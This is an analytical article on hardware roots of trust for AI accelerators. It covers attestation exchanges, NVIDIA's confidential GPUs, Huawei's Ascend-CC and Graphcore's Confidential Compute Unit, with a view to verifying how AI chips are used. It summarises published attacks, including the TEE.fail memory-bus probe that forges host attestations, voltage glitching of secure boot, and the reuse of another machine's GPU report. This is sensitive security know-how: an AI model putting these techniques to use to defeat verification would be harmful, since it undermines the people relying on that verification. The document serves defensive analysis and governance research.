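# Hardware roots of trust for AI accelerators that do not rely on the accelerator itself

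## What a root of trust does, and why one might place it outside the accelerator

A root of trust is a component of a computer system that other parties rely on without checking it. Every check on the rest of the system starts from it. It usually consists of a small amount of unchangeable code and a secret key, both built into hardware. A machine's owner can use it to show a remote customer, regulator or foreign government which device the machine is and what software it has loaded.

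AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units, are chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. In most of them, the root of trust is on the accelerator's own die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, so anyone who doubts the die also has to doubt the evidence the root of trust provides. An external root of trust sits on the circuit board, in the host processor, in a separate die within the same package, or on the path to the network.

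Cloud customers care where the root of trust sits because they run secret models and data on other people's machines. Governments may come to care because they want to monitor whether large AI training runs follow agreed rules. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this, in which a prover owns the accelerators and makes a claim about their use, and a verifier wants to check the claim. Much of the difficulty arises because the prover also keeps the machines in its own building.

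### The attestation exchange

Attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity and state, which a remote party can check. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general form of attestation for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards.

At the factory, the manufacturer gives each device an attestation key, a private signing key that should never leave the hardware. It also issues a signed certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device. Separately, it publishes reference values, which are the hashes of the firmware it approves.

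When the device powers on, code in read-only memory runs first. It measures the next program, the bootloader, by computing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The read-only code stores the hash where the bootloader cannot alter it, then starts the bootloader, which measures the operating system kernel in the same way. Because each stage measures only the next one, nothing measures the read-only code, and the verifier has only the manufacturer's assurance about it. Birkholz and colleagues use "root of trust" for components like this, which somebody has to vouch for because the device generates no evidence about them.

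Secure boot is a related mechanism that limits what the owner can run, whereas measurement only makes it visible. Each boot stage checks the manufacturer's signature on the next and refuses to run code that lacks one. Often it also refuses to load older versions.

The exchange itself is short:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number n, known as a nonce, and sends it to the device.
2. The device joins the nonce to its stored measurements m₁, m₂, … and signs the whole with its attestation key k, which gives σ = Sign(k, n ‖ m₁ ‖ m₂ ‖ …).
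3. The device returns the measurements, the signature σ and its certificate.
4. The verifier checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate, checks σ against the public key in the certificate, confirms that n is the number it sent, and compares each measurement with the reference values.

If everything matches, the verifier can act on the result. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a cloud service that releases the decryption key for an AI model only after this check succeeds, so a machine in the wrong state cannot read the model.

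The nonce prevents the device from replaying an old answer, since a signature over n cannot be older than n. The verifier accepts the evidence only if the time between sending the nonce and checking the reply is below a set limit. This bounds the age of the signature but not of the measurements, which may date from a boot weeks earlier. To bound their age too, the verifier must add the time between measuring and signing, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that it relies on the device to report that time.

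The trusted computing base is everything that must work as intended for the claim to hold. In this exchange it includes the read-only code, the circuits that hash and sign, the storage of the attestation key, the factory process that installed the key, and the manufacturer's own signing key. Anyone who extracts the attestation key can forge evidence of any state. Bartock and colleagues call an element trusted if another element relies on it for something critical, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. The trusted computing base includes every trusted element, whether or not it is trustworthy, so a large one is a bad sign.

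A successful exchange shows that a device with a certified key recorded certain software as loaded. The device's state may change immediately after the signature. The exchange also does not show what data the operator fed in or whether the arithmetic units produced the right results, because the hash of a training program depends only on the program. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how some companies extend the record. Hardware keys sign the software present at the start, and a session key then signs the code and data that the operator loads later. This gives an auditor a log of the code and data, but the auditor still has to assume that the hardware executed the code faithfully.

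Wherever the root of trust is placed, the exchange also cannot show that the prover has no other machines, such as a thousand unreported accelerators in another building. Shavit therefore combines logging on the chip with monitoring of the supply chain, so that nobody can secretly collect chips and understate the total. Such a count may be feasible. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and that very few companies design and manufacture them.

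### The accelerator package and its boundaries

Where an external root of trust could go depends on how an accelerator is put together. The compute die sits at the centre and contains the arithmetic units and some small, fast memories. Several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to it in the same package and hold the model's weights and intermediate results. Each stack has a base die at the bottom, a logic die that all the stack's traffic passes through. The compute die and the stacks rest on a silicon interposer, which carries the wires between them. Most interposers contain only wires, but "active" interposers also contain logic.

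The package sits on a circuit board, along with a small controller that manages power and health. An ordinary server processor, called the host processor, sends the accelerator its programs and data over a PCIe connection. Faster links connect accelerators directly to one another (NVIDIA's version is NVLink), and a network card connects the server to the rest of the data centre. In NVIDIA's GB200 servers, for example, one board carries two GPUs, a host processor and two network cards, and two such boards share a tray.

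Petrie and Aarne give rough data rates for these boundaries, mostly for NVIDIA's H100. The right-hand column shows the H100's peak speed, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, divided by each rate.

| Boundary | Data rate | Peak operations on the die per byte crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die to HBM | about 3 TB/s | about 660 |
| Accelerator to accelerator (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | about 2,200 |
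| Accelerator to host processor (PCIe) | 128 GB/s | about 15,500 |
| Network card (a newer model) | 100 GB/s | about 20,000 |

The H100 is an older chip and its successors move more data, so the ratios are a better guide than the absolute figures. One second of memory traffic would take about 23 seconds to cross the PCIe connection. An observer on that connection therefore cannot see all the memory traffic, and an observer at the memory still misses any data that stays on the die.

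The same rates determine how much computation a guard at each boundary would need. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate one byte. For all PCIe traffic, this comes to roughly 0.5% of the H100's computing power, for NVLink traffic 3%, and for memory traffic 11%. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits could be more efficient, but a guard closer to the compute die can observe more and has to process more.

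The position of a root of trust affects what kind of information it can observe, as well as how much. An accelerator in a large training run, viewed alone, may appear to do only standard matrix multiplication. The traffic between accelerators shows how their computations fit together, so a root of trust on the network side is better placed to support claims about a whole cluster. A network card can also request copies of the accelerator's memory over PCIe, but the request passes through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake the response.

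### Reasons to distrust the die

Birkholz and colleagues require isolation between the part of a device that measures and the part it measures, since otherwise the measured code could tamper with the evidence about itself. They leave the means of isolation open, and it could be a separate process, a dedicated chip, or a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to them. A root of trust on the accelerator die may be well isolated from the software that runs there, but it still shares a designer, a factory and a piece of silicon with everything it measures.

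Accelerator designs are trade secrets, so an outside auditor can hardly verify what a root of trust on the die does. A small separate processor is easier to audit because its designers could publish everything about it without revealing how the accelerator works. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting an auditable "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip to observe the accelerator and sign claims about its use. The proposal, called flexHEG for short, was written with agreements between rival states in mind, where no single inspector would have every side's trust.

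The verifier may also distrust the supplier. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* argues that software alone cannot make up for hardware that undermines it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) similarly objects that users of current TEEs have to assume the manufacturer is honest. This is a realistic concern between states, because a government that expects inspections might influence the design or manufacture of the parts that will later provide evidence of its compliance. Petrie and Aarne concede that subtle weaknesses introduced this way may be very hard to rule out.

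Even honest suppliers make mistakes, and designers of any high-performance processor have to balance security against speed and cost. Researchers regularly find flaws in trusted execution environments (TEEs) that an attacker can exploit without touching the hardware. Physical access gives an attacker more options. On a chip without suitable protection, briefly disturbing the supply voltage during secure boot can make the signature check pass when it should fail, so the chip runs unauthorised firmware.

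Attestation between a prover and a verifier differs from its ordinary use most in the physical access a potential attacker has to the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, observes that companies do not usually design the commercial versions of these technologies to withstand a well-resourced attacker who holds the hardware. In early 2025, for example, NVIDIA did not claim that its confidential computing could resist sophisticated physical tampering. But a prover holds the hardware in private for years.

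These reasons do not all favour an external root equally. An open design addresses the first, and a second supplier helps with the second. But moving the root off the die can weaken protection against an owner with tools. An attacker can tap or replace signals on a board much more easily than signals inside a die, or detach the external component from its accelerator. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne rate integration into the main chip as the most secure option. A secure enclosure, a physical barrier that reveals or responds to tampering, can restore some of the lost security.

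Birkholz and colleagues describe composite devices, in which one component collects signed evidence from the others and passes it on. A separate chip that only forwards the accelerator's own measurements adds almost nothing, even if it forwards them faithfully, because the verifier still depends on the accelerator to produce them correctly. To reduce that dependence, the external chip has to observe or check something itself.

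A more practical reason to place the root of trust outside the accelerator is that it may be faster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Components added to existing machines might be ready in two to four years if integration goes smoothly, and they depend less on the accelerator's manufacturer.

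### Covert and overt adversaries

How strong a root of trust has to be depends on what the prover is willing to risk. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell introduced to cryptography the covert adversary, which will cheat in any way available but does not want to be caught. Shavit models the prover as a covert adversary. The description fits a regulated company or a state that wants to break a treaty and keep its benefits.

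Wanting to stay hidden severely limits such a prover. It has to involve few people, because any of them might talk, although Petrie and Aarne recall that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests. It also risks being caught by random inspection. If the prover has tampered with a fraction f of its accelerators, and an inspector who always recognises tampering examines k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one case is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 1% of the accelerators altered, 300 inspections find at least one about 95% of the time. Against a covert adversary, it is therefore often enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector can recognise.

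An overt adversary does not care about leaving marks of tampering. A state that openly abandons an agreement can assign thousands of specialists to attack the hardware, and once they find a method, they can repeat it across the whole stock of accelerators. Reports are then of little use because everyone already knows about the breach. Only a mechanism that stops the accelerator from working, or destroys it before the attack succeeds, is still useful. CNAS similarly distinguishes covertly from openly adversarial settings, and adds a minimally adversarial setting where much weaker protection is enough.

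The number of devices an attacker must defeat also matters. A prover may have to defeat thousands of roots of trust to escape a limit on computing power, while a thief needs to defeat only one to steal a model's weights.

### Four questions for any design

Four questions apply to every external root of trust: what it can observe, whether it can block or only report, what one has to assume, and what evidence supports it. What it can observe depends largely on its position in the machine, for the bandwidth reasons given above.

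An external root of trust can block data only if the data has to pass through it. A management module on the board sits beside the data path, so it can only report, and an attacker can feed it false readings comparatively easily. An interlock, a component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through, can block that data. But it has to keep up with the traffic and may need an upgrade whenever the accelerator gets faster. Reports may be enough against a covert prover, but a commitment meant to hold against an overt one requires blocking.

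It is easy to undercount the assumptions because an external root has its own trusted computing base. One must trust whoever designed the root, whoever manufactured it and put a key into it, and the wire that connects it to the accelerator. How much one must also trust the accelerator depends on the claim. An interlock can treat the die as a black box if the claim concerns only traffic, such as which machines exchanged data. But a claim about what the die computed requires trusting the die, unless something else checks its results.

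The designs range from products on sale to unbuilt proposals, and the absence of known attacks on an unbuilt design is no evidence that it is secure. Even parts of a single design can be at different stages, as in the flexHEG proposal. By April 2025, a prototype existed that measured an accelerator's power consumption. The version with an interlock in the network card was still a plan, for which Petrie and Aarne envisaged a project costing $10 million to $100 million.

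## The root of trust inside the accelerator: NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

NVIDIA introduced the first commercial confidential computing system for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The system lets cloud customers run a model while keeping the model and the data secret from the server's operator. Its root of trust is on the GPU die, so it is the baseline for judging an external root of trust.

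The GPU cannot provide this protection alone. It needs a confidential virtual machine on the host processor, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the operator's software cannot read it. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The customer's data start in the confidential virtual machine, cross the PCIe connection encrypted, and are decrypted inside the GPU.

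### From a fused key to a released secret

NVIDIA has published only an outline of the steps in between. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs them from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on the die. It also issues a certificate for that key, which leads through intermediate certificates to NVIDIA's root certificate. The patents suggest that only the SEC2 security microcontroller can read the key.

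At power-on, three microcontrollers on the die start in turn. According to an NVIDIA engineer's post on the company's developer forum, the Foundation Security Processor starts first, then the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU, and then SEC2. The Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the GPU System Processor's firmware before launching it. Some systems also have a separate Microchip controller, which the engineer's post lists as an external root of trust. Both this controller and the Foundation Security Processor's own read-only code check that processor's firmware. The controller adds a second check at boot, but the evidence a customer receives still comes from the GPU die.

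The GPU then derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs a report with 64 measurement records covering firmware and configuration. A verifier inside the confidential virtual machine checks this report. It uses one NVIDIA service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked and downloads the reference values from another. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false one.

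The GPU driver and the GPU System Processor set up the encrypted link in a separate handshake, where they agree on a master secret. On an H100, they derive 44 session keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts data there and puts the ciphertext in an unprotected staging buffer. The GPU copies the ciphertext from the buffer and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. A firewall on the GPU stops the host from reading that region over PCIe.

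The last step is to release secrets to the machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Manifold Labs does this on GPU servers with anonymous owners. The company encrypts each virtual machine's disk and gives the key to a key broker. When the virtual machine starts, a small program sends the broker a signed TDX statement of what has booted. The broker releases the disk key only if Intel's attestation service confirms the statement and the measurements match values Manifold Labs computed in advance.

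This first release depends on the host processor's evidence alone. After that, about every 72 minutes, the virtual machine also collects a GPU report and embeds it in a new TDX statement, and the server receives work only if both pass. This nesting is useful because the processor and the GPU have independent TEEs with separate attestation services, as Intel explains. But it ties the GPU to the server only as long as nobody else can sign TDX statements.

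### Parties and components to trust

By the end of these steps, the customer relies on at least four organisations.

| Component | Who controls it | What a failure could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Fused key and read-only boot code | NVIDIA and its chip factory | Forged GPU reports |
| Firmware of the on-die microcontrollers | NVIDIA | False measurements, access to plaintext |
| Certificate and reference-value services | NVIDIA | Approval of bad GPUs or firmware |
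| Host processor and its memory encryption | Intel or AMD | Access to data, forged processor reports |
| GPU driver and libraries in the virtual machine | NVIDIA | Leaks before encryption |
| Operating system in the virtual machine | Customer or hosting platform | Control over the GPU's settings |
| Processor attestation service and key broker | Intel, hosting platform | Release of secrets to the wrong machine |
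| Physical custody of the server | Data-centre operator | Attacks on exposed wires |

The security of a confidential GPU also depends on the host processor. The confidential virtual machine running there holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU, and it has full privileges to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising this virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too, and they cite twelve works that report security flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the newer Blackwell generation keeps this dependence.

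Breaking either of the two roots of trust is enough to expose the data. The verifier program that runs on the processor only compares NVIDIA's signatures and hashes with NVIDIA's reference values, so the processor does not provide an independent check on the GPU. The GPU's measurements do not identify the customer's program, so evidence about the software that drives the GPU has to come from the processor's measurements of the virtual machine.

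NVIDIA's threat model includes an attacker who controls the host's software, tampers with PCIe traffic, rewrites the GPU's firmware or unplugs the GPU. It excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the wires to the HBM. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip. But it would be worthwhile for a determined attacker, because code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them.

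### What outsiders could establish about a closed design

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied the microcontrollers on the die indirectly because the firmware is closed. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed between the drivers and the GPU, intercepted calls to encryption libraries, and compared the results with the patents. They used one H100 at a time, attached to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server.

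The firewall largely worked as NVIDIA describes it. The researchers read every address in a 16-megabyte window through which the host normally controls the GPU, about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, which hides whether a register exists. But 1,042 fields still returned nonzero values, and there is no public documentation for judging whether they are harmless.

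Gu and colleagues also examined six paths by which data travel between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the command path, the driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the bookkeeping in plaintext, including the pointers to the next command. An attacker on the host could read this bookkeeping to follow the GPU's activity, and could change the pointers to repeat, drop or reorder commands. On the path for erasing GPU memory, the signals that report completion are unprotected. The time some transfers take also depends on their size. Gu and colleagues reported these weaknesses to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping as well.

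None of these findings gave the host access to model weights or let it forge a GPU report. However, weights and training data travel on the path the researchers understood least, which belongs to CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs. The relevant CUDA software is closed. The researchers saw it fetch encryption keys but could only infer how it used them, so they marked the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown.

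Gu and colleagues also had to rely partly on inference to identify the root of trust. An NVIDIA talk attributes attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, while the patents attribute it to SEC2. They argue that the difference doesn't affect security because both components lie inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts NVIDIA, but it matters to a verifier who doubts the die that an expert team could not determine from the outside which component produces the evidence.

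### Overheads on Blackwell and links between GPUs

Confidential mode would matter little if it made large workloads impractical. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured its effect on performance at the company Confidential.ai, using an Intel server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with and without confidential mode on the same server, disks and GPUs.

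| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference, 1 GPU, unmodified serving software | 34–39% less throughput |
| Inference, 1 GPU, modified software | usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Inference, 4 GPUs, long answers | about 1.5% less throughput |
| Inference, 8 GPUs, long answers | about 3% less throughput |
| Inference, 8 GPUs, short answers | about 14% less throughput |
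| Training, 8 GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 13% longer per step |
| Training, 8 GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic | 24% longer per step |

The arithmetic runs at almost full speed, and the delays arise where data or commands cross an encrypted boundary. Encrypting the command path adds about 12 microseconds each time the host submits work to the GPU. One inference program made about 185 submissions for each round of new tokens, which added about 2.2 milliseconds (185 × 12 µs) to a round that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Recording a round's work in advance and submitting it as one unit removes most of this delay.

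The 34–39% loss instead occurs because confidential mode makes the GPU wait while each new token travels back to the host. Asad and Grunseid recovered the lost time by moving that transfer to a background process.

Software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of these links by 11–18% and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Training slows down more than inference because the GPUs have to exchange results throughout every step.

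Confidential mode now works across several GPUs within a server. Older texts describe it as limited to a single GPU, which was true of the system that Gu and colleagues tested. Later software for Hopper allowed several GPUs per virtual machine but left the traffic between them unencrypted to preserve speed. The Blackwell measurements cover inference and training on eight GPUs with encrypted links.

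When GPUs in different servers exchange data, confidential mode blocks direct transfers between the network card and GPU memory, so the data must pass through the host processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this detour, so their training figures do not extend to runs across thousands of GPUs. A newer standard for admitting devices into a confidential virtual machine could make the detour unnecessary. Linux gained its first support for the link encryption and device authentication it requires in February 2026.

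Asad and Grunseid assume the system is secure. For instance, they describe model weights as encrypted in GPU memory, whereas Gu and colleagues say code and data must be in plaintext there during computation.

### Memory-bus attacks on the host processor

In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker can break the host processor's part of the chain with inexpensive equipment. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a bus probe, a device inserted on the wires between two chips, in this case the processor and its DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the setup cost less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which a server's owner already has. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity,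 attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

The probe captures only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and work out secrets from the pattern. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers had stronger memory encryption. Intel gave this up on servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

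On a fully updated Intel server, researchers extracted the key the processor uses to certify its attestation keys. With it, they could sign TDX attestations for any software on a machine without TEE protection, and these were accepted as coming from a processor in good standing. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a recent AMD feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software.

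Without extracting a key from any GPU, Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads with no protection. A GPU report proves that a genuine GPU in confidential mode exists somewhere. The customer relies on the processor's TEE for assurance that this GPU is the one doing the work. After forging the processor's evidence, the researchers presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. A fresh nonce does not prevent this, because the other computer's GPU can sign the nonce on request.

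Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had targeted servers with the older DDR4 memory. KU Leuven says the hardware for Battering RAM costs less than 50 euros and the attack requires limited physical access to the motherboard.

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. The affected platforms listed in Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) are the 4th and 5th generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6, which is the processor in the server used for the Blackwell measurements. The announcement repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation.

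A software fix for existing processors is unlikely. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption through a microcode update, the usual way to repair a processor after sale. The researchers observe that operators of the affected services have instead begun to check whether a server is in a secure cloud data centre, or to accept only processors from a list of machines in known locations. These measures make sense for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre but not its other users, but they do little for a verifier whose prover owns the data centre.

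The Manifold Labs system illustrates the difficulty. Its broker ties each virtual machine to the owner's internet address, which makes it harder to copy the encrypted disk and start it elsewhere. But this doesn't stop an owner from using a bus probe on the server without moving it. The system uses Xeon generations that are on Intel's list.

### Ascend-CC and the removal of the host processor

If the host processor is the weak point, one response is to stop relying on it. *Ascend-CC* (2024) presents a design for Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit, that treats even the host's most privileged software as hostile. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as a research architecture in which the accelerator controls access to its own memory and its firmware attests to the sequence of tasks the accelerator runs.

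An attacker who probes the host's memory bus should gain much less here, because the model and data can stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, and the evidence does not depend on a key in the host processor. Attesting to the sequence of tasks also ties the evidence more closely to the actual computation than a list of firmware hashes does. Tests with large language models showed minimal overhead and required no changes to the AI software.

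However, this design relies more on the accelerator. A control processor on the Ascend chip boots a small Linux kernel, runs the firmware and manages the PCIe interfaces. All of this is part of the trusted computing base, as is the code that attests to the tasks. The design leaves a customer who trusts Huawei with one fewer supplier to worry about, but it is worse for a verifier who suspects the accelerator's manufacturer, because the same chip now isolates the workload, runs it and provides all the evidence about it.

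### Which failures an external root would remedy

An external root with a published design would remedy the secrecy most directly, because outsiders could see which component signs the evidence and how. Gu and colleagues could only infer this for NVIDIA's GPUs. But the accelerator's firmware would remain closed, and a hash of it from an open root would still show only that the firmware is a version NVIDIA approved.

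Whether an external root would resist an attack like TEE.fail depends on where it keeps its secrets. Intel's key was vulnerable because the processor worked on it in external memory. If a small security chip holds its keys and working data on its own die, a probe on the memory wires can't read them. But a root of trust inside an Intel or AMD TEE would be just as vulnerable as Intel's key, even though it is external to the accelerator.

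A borrowed GPU report is harder to rule out. A root of trust on the same board could attest that a particular accelerator is present, but only if it can distinguish that accelerator from a distant one whose responses someone is relaying. Otherwise the owner can repeat the same trick with the external root's evidence.

The other weaknesses would mostly remain. A dishonest manufacturer or a leak at the factory can compromise an external root's key just as it can a fused one, although using a different supplier would force an attacker to corrupt two companies. Plaintext in the HBM would still be exposed to anyone who can open the package. An external root that joins the existing chain but cannot independently observe the accelerator's traffic, memory or results only adds another component whose failure breaks the system.

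## A separate security chip on the board: Graphcore's Confidential Compute Unit

In 2020, Microsoft and the chip company Graphcore tested an AI accelerator whose root of trust was a separate chip, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU). The CCU shared a development board with two of Graphcore's accelerators, called Intelligence Processing Units (IPUs). *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes the CCU and new security circuits on the IPU die as parts of a system called IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX).

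ITX was still a prototype three years later. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) reports results from a non-production board and states that "significant work remains" before production. Neither paper describes a product. The 2022 paper lists four authors at Graphcore, and only one of them still worked there in 2023.

### Boot and identity certificates

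The CCU is an ordinary microcontroller from STMicroelectronics. The designers chose it because it has flash memory that the factory can write only once and a mode that blocks access through the debugging port.

When the chip first powers on, boot code in the write-once memory draws a random secret U and stores it where no later code can read it. Even the manufacturer never learns U. On every later start, the keys come from U in three steps:

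1. The boot code checks Graphcore's signature on a second bootloader and measures it, which gives the hash h₁. It derives one secret from U alone and another from U and h₁, then erases its working copy of U.
2. The second bootloader turns these secrets into a card identity key, which depends only on U, and a platform identity key, which depends on U and h₁.
3. It measures the final firmware, which gives h₂, and derives an attestation key that depends on U, h₁ and h₂. It signs a certificate for this key with the platform identity key, erases the other secrets and starts the final firmware.

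Any change to the firmware changes the attestation key, but the card identity key stays the same for the life of the board. Under the proposed production process, Graphcore would certify the card and platform identity keys at the factory.

Updating the second bootloader changes the platform identity key, and Graphcore cannot compute the new key because it does not know U. The card identity key signs a certificate for the new key instead, and Graphcore separately certifies the hash of the new bootloader.

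Vaswani and colleagues point out that because the second bootloader holds the card identity key, a malicious version could certify a platform key under the hash of a different, approved bootloader. Only Graphcore's signature requirement prevents such a version from running. That may satisfy a customer who trusts Graphcore, but a verifier who suspects the company must consider that it could sign a malicious bootloader itself. A stronger variant keeps the card identity key inside the write-once code, but the prototype omits this to keep that code simple.

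### Measuring a job and exchanging keys

ITX allows several parties to train a model together without showing one another their data. One party supplies the training program and others supply data. Each encrypts its contribution on its own machine, creates a fresh pair of key shares (a private x and a public X) and uploads the encrypted files to the server. The job then proceeds as follows:

1. The CCU waits until no data are moving between the host and the IPU. It switches the IPU into trusted mode, wipes the IPU's memory and measures its configuration registers.
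2. The CCU creates its own key shares, a private y and a public Y. It signs a report that covers the configuration registers, the job's manifest, the certificates of all parties and Y. The manifest contains the hash of the program and a schedule for loading the decryption keys.
3. Each party checks the report and computes a shared key w = KDF(x·Y), where KDF is a key-derivation function. The CCU computes the same key as KDF(y·X). The party uses w to encrypt its data keys and a random number, and sends them to the CCU.
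4. The CCU loads the data keys into encryption engines on the IPU die and starts a small loader on every core. The loaders fetch the program from the host's memory in encrypted blocks of up to one kilobyte.
5. The CCU derives the key for the finished model from all parties' random numbers, so the key is unpredictable if at least one party is honest. The trained model leaves the IPU encrypted under this key.

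In trusted mode, only the CCU and a second microcontroller on the board can reach the IPU's memory and configuration registers. Leaving trusted mode requires a reset that wipes the memory and the keys.

Each party can compile the same training script and confirm that it gets the same manifest, so none of them has to trust whoever compiled the program.

ITX attests to much more of the computation than NVIDIA's GPU reports, which cover firmware and configuration. Graphcore's compiler sets in advance what each of the IPU's 1,472 cores does and when data moves, so the program's hash covers the whole course of the computation. On a GPU, by contrast, software on the host keeps issuing commands throughout the job. The ITX prototype did not fully implement this chain of checks, because its loader did not hash the decrypted program and compare the result with the manifest.

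ITX also does not need a TEE on the host processor, because the host handles only encrypted data and the data owners exchange keys directly with the CCU. A memory-bus attack on the host therefore reveals no plaintext. An attacker who uses another board's report gains little, since only the CCU that signed the report can decrypt the keys.

### Performance on small networks

Vaswani and colleagues used one IPU, at a reduced clock speed, to train three sizes of ResNet, a family of image-recognition networks, on a standard set of 50,000 small images. For comparison, they trained the same networks on 48 cores of an AMD server processor, with and without its SEV-SNP protection. The table gives training speed in images per second.

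| Network | AMD, unprotected | AMD, SEV-SNP | IPU, unprotected | IPU, trusted mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 1,403 | 1,276 | 27,430 | 17,342 |
| ResNet-56 | 482 | 446 | 8,846 | 7,734 |
| ResNet-110 | 239 | 212 | 2,939 | 2,849 |

The headline overhead in both papers is below 5%, but only the largest network achieved this. ResNet-110 took 3% longer in trusted mode, ResNet-56 14% and ResNet-20 58%.

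At these speeds, protection added 34 seconds to both training runs, lengthening the ResNet-20 run from about 58 to 92 seconds and the ResNet-110 run from 1,089 to 1,123 seconds. Setting up and closing the protected session accounts for 96% of the overhead, and encryption during training for the remaining 4%. In a training run of several weeks, the fixed time spent on setup and closing would hardly matter.

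In trusted mode, the IPU was 13 to 17 times as fast as the protected AMD processor. Most of this advantage is unrelated to the security design, since the IPU was already 12 to 20 times as fast without protection.

The results also provide little evidence about large models. The prototype used only one of the board's two IPUs and had no encryption for the links between them. On NVIDIA's Blackwell servers, encrypting such links is one of the main sources of overhead in confidential training. As for security, Vaswani and colleagues checked that the new circuits worked as specified but left attempts to defeat them for future work.

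### External identity and external check

The CCU holds the keys and signs the reports, but circuits on the IPU die perform most of the functions the reports describe. These circuits keep the host out of the IPU's memory, wipe that memory and decrypt incoming data. The CCU issues commands and reads the configuration registers, but it cannot independently verify that the die executed the commands.

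An IPU with a hidden backdoor could return the expected register values while leaving its memory open to the host, or leak the data keys that the CCU loads into it. The CCU would then sign a false report even though it was working correctly. Vaswani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that attackers cannot corrupt either chip.

An external root of trust might provide two services. The first is an external identity, a set of keys held outside the accelerator that a verifier uses to recognise the machine and accept its reports. The second is an external check, which is evidence about the accelerator's behaviour that the accelerator cannot forge. The CCU provides an external identity but almost no external check.

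The CCU can block some jobs by refusing to load the data keys. This protects data owners who give their keys only to the CCU. It does not restrict a prover who owns both the data and the board, since the prover can leave the IPU in normal mode and train on unencrypted data. The CCU would produce no report on that work, so a verifier would have to detect it some other way.

The separate chip adds an independent supplier only in a weak sense. STMicroelectronics makes the hardware, but Graphcore signs the firmware and would certify the keys. A verifier who distrusts Graphcore would need another organisation to do both, and would still have to trust the IPU die.

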